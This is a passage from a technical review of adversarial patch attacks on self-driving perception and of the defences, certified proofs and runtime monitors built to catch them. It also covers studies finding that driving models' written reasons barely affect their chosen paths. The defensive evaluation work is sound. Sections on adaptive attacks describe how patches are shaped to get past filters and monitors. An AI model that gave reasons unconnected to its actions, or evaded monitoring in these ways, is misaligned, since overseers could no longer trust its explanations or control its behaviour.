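*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that also write text, points out that the text and path a model produces can both come from the same image features without one causing the other. If a model writes "slowing for a pedestrian" and the car slows, an assessor who takes the sentence as an explanation may therefore be wrong.

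To test for a causal link, Manalu and colleagues replaced a model's own reasoning with an altered version and let it generate the path again. Any change of wording can shift the path a little, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

effect of meaning = change in path after altered reasoning − change in path after paraphrase

Across the four models and two benchmarks tested, altering the meaning had only a small effect compared with blanking the cameras.

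*CausalDriveBench* (2026) supports the finding that a model's written reasons are only weakly linked to its actions. It reports that Alpamayo 1.5 produced nearly identical paths when given contradictory reasons for the same scene, such as emergency braking and hard acceleration. However, *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites VLADriveBench, a test in CARLA, in which Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning did shape its actions, while the reasoning of another model, ORION, did not. The scenes and measures differ, which may explain the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, a safety case should not use a model's written reasons as evidence of why the car acted, unless the manufacturer has tested the link on that model.

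### A test procedure

1. List every output of the model and find out which ones can affect the car. Keep the command, starting speed and software version the same throughout a comparison.
2. Run each approach with an ordinary advertisement on the billboard or panel, then with the misleading text or patch in the same place, and once with the panel blank.
3. Include legitimate signs, such as "road closed", that require a change of plan. Report how often the car obeys them separately from how often misleading text changes its plan.
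4. Repeat the scenes with and without the pedestrian, choosing ones in which nothing else requires the car to brake. In edited images, remove shadows and reflections too. Manalu and colleagues discarded images in which, for example, the glare of a deleted car's tail-lights remained.
5. Besides distance, light and viewing angle, vary text size, rotation, blur and contrast, as *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), a study of text in images, does.
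6. Let the model drive in closed loop and count collisions, missed stops, needless stops and departures from the road. Run the clean version of each scene several times to measure ordinary variation.
7. Compare the stated reason with the path, then alter the reason and use a paraphrase as the control. Record cases where the text mentions the pedestrian and the car does not slow.

The clean and patched results for each approach should be compared as a pair, because the total number of collisions in each condition doesn't show how many approaches changed outcome. Suppose a car hits the pedestrian in 4 of 100 clean approaches and in 20 of the same 100 with a patch, and 3 approaches end in a collision both times. Then 17 approaches end in a collision only with the patch, and 1 only without it. If the patch had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 1 would occur by chance in about one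 in 7,000 such tests.

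## Choosing a defence and testing it against an informed attacker

A developer whose detector fails against patches can train the network on attacked images, remove patches from each image before detection, or add a certified defence, which comes with a mathematical proof that the output is correct for every attack within a stated limit. Training on attacked images adds no computation in the car, so it is the natural defence to try first.

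### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, software alters each batch of training images to raise the network's error as far as it can, and then adjusts the network to lower its error on the altered images. The developer is looking for the network settings θ that minimise

mean over images x of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ is the alteration, y the correct answer and L the loss, a measure of error. The maximum is the expensive part, because it requires a fresh attack on every image throughout training.

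*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this computation by using a single pass through the network to update both the attack and the network's settings. Each object in a training image has a 50% chance of receiving a patch. The method divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half to which the network's error is most sensitive. It also adds faint noise to the whole image, changing each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. Training the detector Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for an earlier method that used only noise.

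The table gives average precision for people, with each attack computed against the network under test.

| Attack | Standard training | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| Held patch of 2019 | 37.3% | 77.6% |
| Clothing texture of 2022 | 0.2% | 60.2% |
| Camouflage-style clothing | 0.3% | 56.4% |

The clothing results come from a computer-generated person placed on photographs. For real clothing, Li and colleagues provide only four videos and report no detection rate.

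The faint noise was essential. A network trained with patches alone scored 35.4% against the held patch, slightly below the undefended network, and under 2% against both kinds of clothing. The benefit also depends on the detector. For FCOS, which has a different design, the same training raised the score against the held patch only from 53.9% to 58.0%. The team did not test any YOLO detector.

The loss on ordinary images was only 0.8 points, but it was measured mostly on photographs of large, upright people, so a developer still has to measure it for small, distant pedestrians. To limit the loss, teams leave part of the training data unaltered. *IPG* (2025) keeps half of it clean, and *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) adds a patch with a probability of only 25%.

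### Finding and removing patches

A developer who cannot retrain the detector can put a filter in front of it that finds patches and blanks them out. Some filters smooth areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Others use a second network, trained either to outline patches or to recognise what ordinary images look like and flag anything else.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared nine defences on 11 detectors, using patches designed to hide people. Across the detectors, the mean average precision for people under attack was 30.7% without a defence and 76.5% with the best one, NutNet. This mean can mislead, because on YOLOv7 NutNet lowered the score under attack from 65.1% to 63.7%.

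PAD, another of the nine, came close to NutNet with 76.1% but needed about 30 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres. In Zheng and colleagues' photographs of printed patches, PAD also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image, which has the same result for a pedestrian as a successful hiding attack.

Defences vary widely in how much they reduce detection performance on ordinary images. In tests by Li and colleagues, the SAC filter left the score for unattacked people at 96.2%, while the Jedi filter lowered it to 92.3%.

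Filters also tend to work less well against patches their developers did not anticipate. SAC left the score unchanged at 73.5% against one patch designed to look natural, although this patch was fairly weak even without SAC. Training on a wider range of patches helps. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their own collection, its score against a T-shirt pattern outside that collection rose from 34.3% to 64.5%.

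### Proving a sign's label with masks

With a mask large enough to cover the patch, software could remove the attack without recognising it. The difficulty is that nobody knows where the patch is. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, solve this for classifiers with two rounds of masking:

1. Choose a set of masks such that every possible patch position lies wholly inside at least one of them.
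2. Classify the image once under each mask. If all the labels agree, output that label.
3. If they disagree, take each masked image whose label is in the minority and add every mask in turn as a second mask. If the label stays the same under all of them, output it.
4. If no minority label passes this check, output the majority label.

To certify the defence for a picture, a tester classifies the clean picture, whose correct label is known, under every pair of masks. If every classification is correct, no patch that fits inside one mask can change the defence's output for that picture.

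The proof is that when a mask covers the patch, the masked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so its label is correct. At least one label in the first round is therefore correct, so if all the labels agree, they are all correct.

If the first masks give different labels, the defence accepts a minority label only if it stays the same under every second mask. A wrong minority label fails this check because the first mask that produced it did not cover the patch, but one of the second masks will, and the label then changes to the correct one. A correct minority label passes because the first mask that covers the patch keeps producing it under every second mask. If the correct label is in the majority, every wrong label fails and the defence returns the majority label.

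The masks have to be larger than the patch. For a patch *p* pixels wide and masks spaced *s* pixels apart, each mask must be at least

m = p + s − 1

pixels wide. With fewer masks the software runs faster, but the spacing grows, and each mask hides more of the sign. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels, describes the same trade-off.

On ImageNet, a general collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the picture. Signs are harder because their meaning often lies in a small central symbol. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied the defence to pictures from the German benchmark. The patch was 20 pixels wide in a 128 by 128 pixel picture, or 2.4% of the area. If a 76 cm sign filled the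 picture, the patch would be about 12 cm wide. The defence used 36 masks, each 38 pixels wide, so there were 666 combinations of one or two masks to check.

In a small network with normal training, a mask at the edge of the picture caused errors in about 3% of cases, while a mask over the centre caused errors in 50% to 59%. Speed-limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same when their digits are hidden. Saxena and colleagues therefore trained networks on masked pictures. The table shows accuracy for a larger network, ResNet-50, on 2,000 test pictures.

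| Training | Ordinary signs, no defence | Ordinary signs, defence | Certified | Attacked signs, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| On masked pictures | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

In total, the defence lowers accuracy on ordinary signs from 99.2% to 93.7%, which multiplies the errors by about eight. Saxena and colleagues aimed their patches at the undefended network and placed them at random, so a better attacker could push accuracy below 85.7%, but no single patch of this size can push it below 60.0% on these pictures. The team trained each network once and did not print any patches.

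The defence runs the network 36 times for each sign if the labels agree, and up to 666 times if they do not. An attacker can make the labels disagree, so the car's computer must be fast enough to complete all 666 runs in the time available.

### Proving that a detector still finds a person

A detector has to find an unknown number of objects, so a defence cannot require the masked images to all yield the same single label. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) needs only one good box in one patch-free image, a weaker condition that suits hiding attacks.

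The software draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blanks out one side and runs the detector on the other, then swaps the sides. If a line does not cross the patch, one of the two masked images will not contain the patch. The software does not need the patch's size or shape as an input. It then adds the boxes from the masked images to those from the original, removes duplicates and merges the rest.

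An attacker might try to exploit the removal of duplicates, so the proof has to show that a good box cannot vanish at this step. The software deletes a box only if a box from the original image covers more than a fraction τ of it. If the box from the masked image has area B, of which E lies outside the person, and the person has area A, some box in the final output must cover more than

(τ·B − E) / A

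of the person. Suppose a person measures 40 by 100 pixels, and the detector finds the upper 70 rows in a masked image. With τ = 0.6, the final output contains a box labelled "person" that covers more than 0.6 × 2,800 / 4,000 = 42% of the body. The tester repeats this check for every permitted patch position and certifies the person only if all of them pass.

The guarantee can show that someone is there, but not exactly where. It sets no upper limit on the size of the box, so it could not support the 50 cm accuracy that Gauerhof and colleagues require at a crossing. It also does not stop an attacker from adding false detections of people.

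Xiang and colleagues report that ObjectSeeker lowers performance on ordinary images by about 1%. It certified two to six times as many objects as an earlier defence. That defence had certified only about 30% of objects on one general dataset and 10% on another, even when the patch was small and far from the object. Zheng and colleagues ran ObjectSeeker with 30 lines in each direction, which requires processing 120 masked images plus the original for every frame. With one patch per person, YOLOv3 scored 69.2% with ObjectSeeker, 87.4% with NutNet and 32.2% with no defence. NutNet did better against this attack, but it has no proven minimum performance against others.

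### Proofs for small changes to every pixel

Masks are useless if an attacker can change the whole image slightly. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), covers such changes for classifiers. The software adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and outputs the most common label. If a noisy copy receives that label with a probability of at least *p*, where *p* is above one half, no change smaller than

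R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the output. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability *p*. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

If 1,000 noisy copies of a sign all receive the same label, the tester can say with 99.9% confidence that *p* is at least 0.993, for which Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.46. With σ = 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, the radius R is about 0.61. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so an attacker could change each by 0.011, or just under 3 of 255 brightness levels, without changing the label.

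This radius is tiny compared with the change a sticker makes. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes each of its three colour values by 1, a change of size √3, or about 1.73. The method also runs the network a thousand times per sign in this example, and the network has to work on noisy images, which usually makes it less accurate. Li and colleagues reject smoothing-based certification for detectors because it covers only very small changes and is slow.

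Formal verification analyses the network's calculations instead of testing random samples. The tester states a range for every pixel, and software works out the range of every value in the network, layer by layer. If a neuron computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible score for "stop" is higher than the highest possible score for any other sign, the label is proved for every image within the pixel ranges. The calculated ranges are often too wide to prove the label, because they ignore that neurons share inputs. The software then splits the problem into smaller cases, whose number can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

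In 2023, VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification software, included 45 problems on German traffic signs. Postovan and Eraşcu describe them in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks for Enhanced Traffic Sign Recognition*. The pictures measured 30, 48 or 64 pixels on each side, and the networks had between 0.9 and 1.7 million parameters. The task in each problem was to determine whether the label could change if every pixel changed by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 levels out of 255. With eight minutes per problem, four of the seven programs each solved between 6 and 36 problems, and some of the answers were wrong. These totals count problems solved by finding an altered picture that the network misreads as well as those solved by proving robustness.

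### Attacks outside the proofs

Each certificate applies to one labelled test picture and one kind of change. A certificate against a single patch 12 cm wide does not apply to a 20 cm patch, or to the border patch of Ji and colleagues, which no single compact mask would cover. A shadow or projected light can alter the whole sign by far more than a smoothing radius allows. The certificates do not cover projected pedestrians either, because these contain no adversarial pattern.

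The proofs for classifiers also start from a picture already cropped to the sign, so they don't cover a detector that fails to find the sign. A certificate earned on clear German test pictures does not extend to a faded sign in fog. Xiang and colleagues likewise note that PatchCleanser's certified share of a labelled test set estimates how robust the defence will be in use but does not guarantee the answer for a new image.

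*DorPatch* (2024) exploits the limit on patch shape by spreading the pattern over several parts of the image and optimising it to keep working when masks hide some of them. No single mask then removes the whole pattern, and PatchCleanser can return a wrong label. The theorem still holds, because it assumes one compact patch. Worse, all the masked versions of an attacked image can agree on the wrong label, so software that treats this agreement as a certificate during driving would report a wrong answer as guaranteed.

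### Attacks designed for the defence

DorPatch is an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. If a defence's protection has not been proved, only adaptive attacks can show how much it gives, because an attacker who learns about a filter can account for it when searching for a pattern. The next table compares four filters on Faster R-CNN. Zheng and colleagues computed their patches against the detector alone, while Li and colleagues computed theirs against the detector and filter together.

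| Filter | Attacker ignores the filter (Zheng and colleagues) | Attacker targets the filter (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 37.3% |
| LGS | 80.6% | 24.1% |
| NAPGuard | 85.8% | 47.0% |
| SAC | 65.8% | 57.1% |
| Jedi | 68.1% | 64.4% |

The two studies used different images and patches, so the drop in each row is only a rough measure of what the attacker gains. Even so, the ranking changed noticeably. NAPGuard was the best of the four against an attacker who ignored the defence, but Jedi was the best against one who took it into account. The detector did worse with LGS, which smooths areas of sharp contrast, than with no defence. An attacker can get round LGS by making the patch smoother.

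Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks and describe SAC as easy to bypass, but it kept more than half its score in Li and colleagues' tests. An assessor should rely on the more damaging result, since a weaker one may only mean that the team failed to find an effective attack. The same caution applies to PAD. Zheng and colleagues found it relatively robust, which they attribute to its large, complex network making it difficult to compute gradients, the measurements that show which way to change each pixel.

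A defence can appear robust because it obscures the gradients that attackers use, and this has misled researchers before. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently published defences and found that seven relied on obscured gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, for example by replacing a step that blocks gradients with a smooth approximation.

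Some papers do not attempt an adaptive attack. Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, altered stop signs in the CARLA simulator with patterns based on earlier papers. The simulated car stopped in time when they either adjusted its braking to the sign's distance or added a side camera. An attacker who knew about the side camera could include its view when searching for a pattern, and the adjusted braking still depends on detecting the sign early enough.

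Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) detect attacks by comparing camera views and successive frames. In *AD²*, they argue that adaptive attacks may require too much computation to be feasible against real-time systems. That may be true for an attacker who has to interfere with a camera's electronics while the car is moving, but one who prints a patch can spend weeks computing it beforehand.

Testers can check whether their adaptive attack is effective. It should succeed more often as they enlarge the patch or run the search for longer. A patch computed on the target detector should also do more damage than one transferred from another detector, as it did in the tests by Li and colleagues. If the transferred patch does more damage, the search is probably failing and the defence may be weaker than it looks.

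### A worked choice

Suppose a defence raises the share of attacked pedestrians that a car detects from 20% to 70%, but lowers the share of ordinary pedestrians from 95% to 93%. Let *q* be the fraction of encounters that involve an attack. The share of pedestrians missed is

without the defence: 0.05(1 − q) + 0.80q

with the defence: 0.07(1 − q) + 0.30q

The two are equal when q = 0.02 / 0.52, or about 3.8%. The defence reduces total misses only if more than 1 encounter in 26 involves an attack.

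| Share of encounters with an attack | Missed per 100,000, no defence | Missed per 100,000, defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| 0.1% | 5,075 | 7,023 |
| 1% | 5,750 | 7,230 |
| 10% | 12,500 | 9,300 |

An attack on 1 pedestrian in 26 is hard to imagine across a whole fleet, so on these figures the defence would probably cause more deaths than it prevented. The defence could still be right for a driverless shuttle on a site where someone has already attacked the cars. The calculation treats every miss as equally harmful. If a missed pedestrian under attack were ten times as likely to die, perhaps because the attacker chose a fast road, the break-even point would fall to about 0.4% of pedestrians.

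Nobody knows the value of *q*. Crash reports don't show whether a pedestrian was missed because of darkness or a printed shirt, and investigators have little reason to keep the shirt. A manufacturer could search recordings of 3,000 encounters for known patterns. If it found none, the zero-failure formula would put the past rate below about 0.1%, but only for patterns that the search can recognise. The past rate also predicts the future rate poorly, since attacks can spread quickly and the choice of defence affects which attacks people try.

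Because *q* is so uncertain, a developer gains most by reducing the loss of recall on ordinary pedestrians. If the defence detected 90% of attacked pedestrians instead of 70%, the break-even point would fall only from 3.8% to 2.8%. If it still detected 70% but lowered recall on ordinary pedestrians by 0.1 percentage points instead of 2, the break-even point would fall to 0.2%, or about 1 encounter in 500.

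## Catching perception errors while driving: monitors, tracking and other sensors

Even a well-defended detector will miss some pedestrians, and when it does, the planning software receives the same output as it would on an empty road. Carmakers can therefore add a runtime monitor, a separate check that flags untrustworthy perception output while the car drives. The monitor may look for unfamiliar images, estimate the chance of an error, compare successive frames, or compare the camera with another sensor or a map.

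### Unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution detector measures how much an image differs from the network's training data. One common method condenses the network's internal values for each training image into a list of numbers. In the car, it computes the same kind of list for each new image and measures its distance to the fifth-closest list from the training images. The detector raises an alarm if this distance exceeds a threshold, which researchers often set so that 5% of harmless images cause a false alarm.

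*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether such distances predict missed people. The detector YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in 2,693 general photographs and 65.1% of those in the photographs that the distance check accepted, so the check did little better than rejecting photographs at random. Two other novelty methods reached 65.4% and 65.5%. These methods flag only unfamiliar images, but a detector can easily miss a small or half-hidden person in a familiar scene.

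The team's own monitor learns from examples of the detector's misses. It converts the detector's internal values and those of DINO, a general-purpose image network, into two vectors of 64 numbers each, then compares them. Training makes the vectors point in similar directions when the detector has found everyone and in different directions when it has missed someone. The monitor raises an alarm if the cosine of the angle between them falls below 0.843. In photographs that raised no alarm, the detector found 84.5% of the people. For photographs with rain, snow or fog, the improvement was much smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%.

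These gains come from leaving out the rejected photographs, since the monitor does not find any of the people the detector missed. On the road, a person in a rejected frame is still in front of the car. The monitor also gave no warning about the 15.5% of people in accepted photographs whom the detector missed.

A novelty detector can miss a patch because the patch covers only a small part of the image, and an adaptive attack can also optimize the patch against the detector's novelty score. In tests by Sahu and colleagues, one novelty method perfectly separated blurred camera images from clean ones but could not distinguish clean images from those with faint computed changes. *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of attacks on roadside pedestrian detectors, describes a printed pattern without the sharp seams that the patch filter NAPGuard reacts to.

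An alarm also does not show why an image is unfamiliar. The rare European sign and the Chinese sign in Hodge and colleagues' example could both trigger one. The European sign calls for better training data, but the Chinese sign may mean the car is somewhere it should not be driving itself.

### Uncertainty wrappers for traffic signs

Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software institute, use an uncertainty wrapper, a program outside the network, to estimate the chance of a network error. The wrapper sorts images into groups by conditions such as rain, darkness and dirt on the lens. Developers count the network's errors in each group on separate calibration images, then calculate an upper limit on the error rate with 99.9% confidence. If the network makes no errors on 200 images, the zero-failure formula gives a limit of about 3.4%. Lowering the limit to 0.72% requires about 960 error-free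 images.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) extended the wrapper to a series of images of the same sign. The extended wrapper also uses how many of the network's answers so far agree with the majority and how certain each answer was. It was tested on pictures from the German benchmark with simulated weather and dirt. The network misread 7.89% of single images. Taking a majority vote over the images so far lowered the average error rate to 5.57%, and the error rate at the tenth image was 3.69%.

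A vote over ten images of the same sign was wrong for about 37 signs in 1,000. If the errors had been independent, it would have been wrong for fewer than one in 1,000, but fog or dirt affects all the images taken as the car approaches a sign. For the same reason, multiplying the uncertainties of successive images greatly underestimated the combined uncertainty.

The extended wrapper gave its lowest limit, 0.72%, to 65.9% of readings. A carmaker could set the threshold at 0.72%, but the car would have to treat the other 34.1% as doubtful. The 99.9% confidence level is probably too high, at least if the calculation treats every calibration image as independent, because the images showed only 392 series of sign pictures, each repeated under 28 simulated settings.

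A wrapper can miss a sticker attack because a sticker can fool the network in good weather too. If the network gives the same wrong answer in every frame, the agreement between frames lowers the estimated uncertainty. The wrapper also starts from a picture of a sign, so it cannot warn about a sign the detector missed. Groß and colleagues left out a planned check that the car is in its intended area, for example by using GPS to confirm that it is in Germany.

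### Consistency over time

A person rarely disappears from the middle of a street within half a second. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) uses this fact to detect patches that hide objects. The software computes the mean squared difference between the detector's outputs for two frames half a second apart. This averaged 25.5 (standard deviation 6.2) for two clean frames and 46.9 (standard deviation 4.7) when one frame contained a patch. If both sets of values are normally distributed, a threshold of 40 would catch about 93% of patches and wrongly flag about 1% of clean pairs.

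That comparison works when the patch comes into view between the two frames. Once both frames contain the patch, the outputs for them may match again. The comparison can also raise a false alarm when a parked van suddenly hides a pedestrian.

Other software checks whether an object's motion fits the class the detector gave it. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes PercepGuard, which predicts an object's class from how its bounding box moves and changes size, and raises an alarm if this class differs from the detector's label. In real-world tests with displayed and projected patches, PercepGuard detected 96% of attacks on average.

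Later tests of PercepGuard by other teams were less favourable. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) reports a score of 0.781 out of 1, combining missed attacks and false alarms, on 147 sequences in which the detector mistook cars for pedestrians. The attack in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) moved boxes only slightly, and PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes. In *FlyTrap* (2025), a study of systems that follow a single target, its detection rate was only 2.8% against an attack designed with the check in mind, which is below the 5% false-alarm rate originally reported for harmless driving scenes.

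Such checks can still make attacks harder. Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) report in *VOGUES* that attackers who knew about the paper's newer check needed changes 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on tracking. But a successful hiding attack may leave no box, and then a check that compares a box's motion with its label has nothing to examine.

To catch complete misses, *TRIM* (2026) tracks the detector's internal values, rather than its output boxes, over several frames. On recorded lidar data, it predicted missed objects better than a matching single-frame monitor. Attacks that work in every frame are still difficult to catch. According to *AdvSerial*, a multi-frame detector filtered out attack patterns with inconsistent effects, but not the study's own pattern, which suppressed detections consistently across camera views.

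Sahu and colleagues' monitor combined three overlapping camera views with two successive frames and classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. The training data contained the same three kinds of attack as the test, and the simulated attackers did not know about the monitor. The perfect score is therefore little evidence that the monitor would detect a new kind of attack.

### Agreement with other sensors or a map

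Lidar can reveal a miss when it measures a solid object in the car's path where the camera has detected nothing. Developers must decide how large the object has to be, how far apart the two sensors' estimates of its position may be, and how many frames the disagreement must last. A low threshold finds more missed people but also reacts to bushes and plastic bags. The comparison can also expose a projected image of a pedestrian, which has no solid body, but it fails if rain or snow affects both sensors.

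A monitor can also check for disagreement between two outputs from the same camera. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a test car approached a printed stop sign from 50 metres away. The object detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but a second network, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, still found it, and the monitor detected the disagreement. The attacker had designed the adversarial pattern for the object detector alone, so the trial does not show what would happen if a pattern targeted both networks.

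The car can compare its reading of a sign with the sign stored on a map for that place. This would reveal an error if the car read a poster on a motorway as a 5 km/h limit, and the map could also show a stop sign that is hidden from view. The developer has to decide how far apart the detected and mapped positions may be, and how old the map entry may be.

A map does not include a temporary sign that a road crew put up this morning, so a car that ignored every sign missing from its map could drive into roadworks at full speed. The four production cars in the car-park tests displayed real signs that no map contained, so they did not require signs to match a map. A disagreement with the map is a reason for caution, but it does not show which source is right. Maps also do not show where pedestrians are.

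### Do several sensors make camera attacks harmless?

The usual argument for sensor fusion is that an attacker would have to fool every sensor at once. This is reasonable for a printed shirt, since ink changes the colours in the camera image but barely affects the shape that lidar measures. But whether the attacker has to fool every sensor also depends on how the car combines them. In a design like SMIRK's, which brakes only if radar and camera both detect the pedestrian, fooling the camera is enough to prevent braking.

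Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, attacked both sensors with one object. Their software reshaped an ordinary item, such as a traffic cone, so that it looked slightly worn or broken. The new shape altered both the camera image and the distances that lidar measured. When the attackers had full knowledge of the fusion programs in Apollo and Autoware.AI, the attack succeeded in more than 91% of cases across three types of object. Objects made for one program also worked against another about 75% of the time.

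A 3D-printed object escaped detection by a car-mounted lidar in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature set-up with both camera and lidar, the attack's success rate was 85% to 90% over 20 positions. In simulation, a car running the Apollo driving software hit a cone with an altered shape in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. The experiments did not include a production car or a pedestrian, and a person's shape is much harder to alter than a cone's. The fusion programs did not use radar. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes another study in which one type of reflecting object fooled camera, lidar and radar.

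Fusing camera and lidar data can introduce a weakness that the camera alone does not have. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving* (2023), Yang, Ji and colleagues added a limited number of false lidar points above a car and left the camera image unchanged. The fusion network then failed to detect the car. A separate camera detector that could trigger braking might still have detected it.

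The argument for fusion is much weaker for signs, because only the camera can read their text. Radar and lidar may confirm that a metal plate stands beside the road, but they can't distinguish a 30 from an 80. A sticker that changes the number therefore has to cause an error in only one sensor, and the map is the only other source that could reveal it.

### About 105 false alarms for each true one

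Even a seemingly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms, because unsafe frames are rare. Let *u* be the share of unsafe frames, *c* the share of these that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of safe frames that it wrongly flags. Then

false alarms per true alarm = f(1 − u) / (c·u)

Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 is unsafe, and the monitor catches 95% of unsafe frames and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. A million frames contain 100 unsafe ones, of which the monitor catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 safe frames, or about 105 false alarms for each true one. At ten frames a second, that averages one false alarm every ten seconds.

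Researchers often accept even higher rates. *EvoEye* (2026), a study of a monitor for Apollo, sets thresholds for false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%. At 5%, there would be 526 false alarms for each true one in the example. Zimmermann and colleagues also used 5%, but they tested on photographs in which the detector missed more than a third of the people. An alarm is much more likely to be correct on those photographs than on a road where misses are rare.

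In this example, false alarms would outnumber true ones if the monitor flagged more than about 1 safe frame in 10,500. Waiting for several alarms in a row would help if false alarms were independent, but an unusual shop window can trigger one in every frame until the car has passed it. Waiting also uses up distance that the car may need for braking. It is better to ignore alarms about objects that the car could not hit, but this requires a monitor that can locate the problem. The monitor of Zimmermann and colleagues cannot do this because it only assesses the image as a whole.

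### What the car should do on an alarm

If a car braked hard at every alarm, the vehicle behind might hit it. Excessive caution can also delay a trip. Sahu and colleagues tested Interfuser, a driving program with a safety controller that limits its actions. In a simulated drive without an attack, Interfuser completed only 74% of the route before time ran out, because it drove slowly and made needless stops.

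The response should therefore depend on how strong the evidence is and how soon a collision could occur. For a single weak alarm, the car can stop accelerating and leave more space ahead. With the half-second delay and 7 m/s² braking used earlier, slowing from 50 to 40 km/h shortens the stopping distance from 21 to 14 metres. Hard braking makes sense when an independent sensor finds an object in the car's path. If the monitor keeps reporting a fault, a driverless car needs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over in a safe place.

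If the car is unsure of a speed-limit reading, choosing the lowest possible limit could make it slow suddenly on a motorway. It can instead keep to the last confirmed limit while it looks for another sign, or ask the driver. But a warning to the driver cannot replace automatic braking for a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, because a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond travels 35 metres at 50 km/h.

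### Emergency braking and drivers in the OpenPilot study

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested how well emergency braking and drivers can correct errors in lane keeping and following distance. They connected OpenPilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add to many cars, to a driving simulator. In each run, the car started at 50 mph and approached slower traffic.

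The team changed the network's output directly instead of showing patches to the camera. They used amounts reported in earlier patch studies, such as adding 10 to 38 metres to the distance to the vehicle ahead. In other runs, they altered the steering curve by 3%, or changed both values. They ran each type of attack 120 times. Without any intervention, every attacked run ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane. The attacks did not cause all of these accidents, because 12 of 120 runs without an attack also ended in an accident.

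The simulated driver reacted after 2.5 seconds. Automatic emergency braking received either the same false distance as OpenPilot or correct data from an independent source. The table shows the share of accidents that each intervention prevented.

| Intervention | Distance attack | Steering attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Emergency braking, false distance | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
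| Emergency braking, independent data | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver, command limits and braking with independent data | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

The command limits in the last row block extreme acceleration and deceleration. Independent data helped most when the attack affected distance, but the 100% figure applies to a source that the attack could not affect, and a real radar would also make ordinary errors. Braking helped less when the attack affected steering, though it sometimes stopped the car before it left the lane.

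Adding safety functions could also reduce the share of accidents prevented. Against the combined attack, the driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents, but the full set of interventions prevented only 51.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to emergency braking, which took priority over the driver's actions. Faster reactions helped most against the steering attack, where drivers who reacted in one second prevented 77.5% of accidents, compared with 40% for those who took 3.5 seconds.

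The driver followed fixed rules, and the study included no pedestrians or traffic signs. The results support giving emergency braking its own data source, but they do not show how often such a system would save a pedestrian the camera missed.

### Perception contracts

A monitor's alarm does not tell the car where the missing or misplaced object is. A perception contract goes further by stating which outputs the perception software may produce for each true situation. Let *x* be the true state, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, and M(x) the set of permitted outputs. The contract has two conditions:

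- Conformance: in the listed environments, the software's output for *x* always lies in M(x).
- Correctness: whichever output in M(x) the controller receives, the car stays within a chosen set of safe states.

While driving, the car knows the output *y* but not the true state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore use the contract in reverse:

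M⁻¹(y) = all states x for which y is in M(x)

The software picks the riskiest of these states that is still in the safe set, and the controller treats it as the true state. If the camera measures a gap of 20 metres but the true gap could be anywhere from 14 to 23, the car behaves as if the gap were 14 metres.

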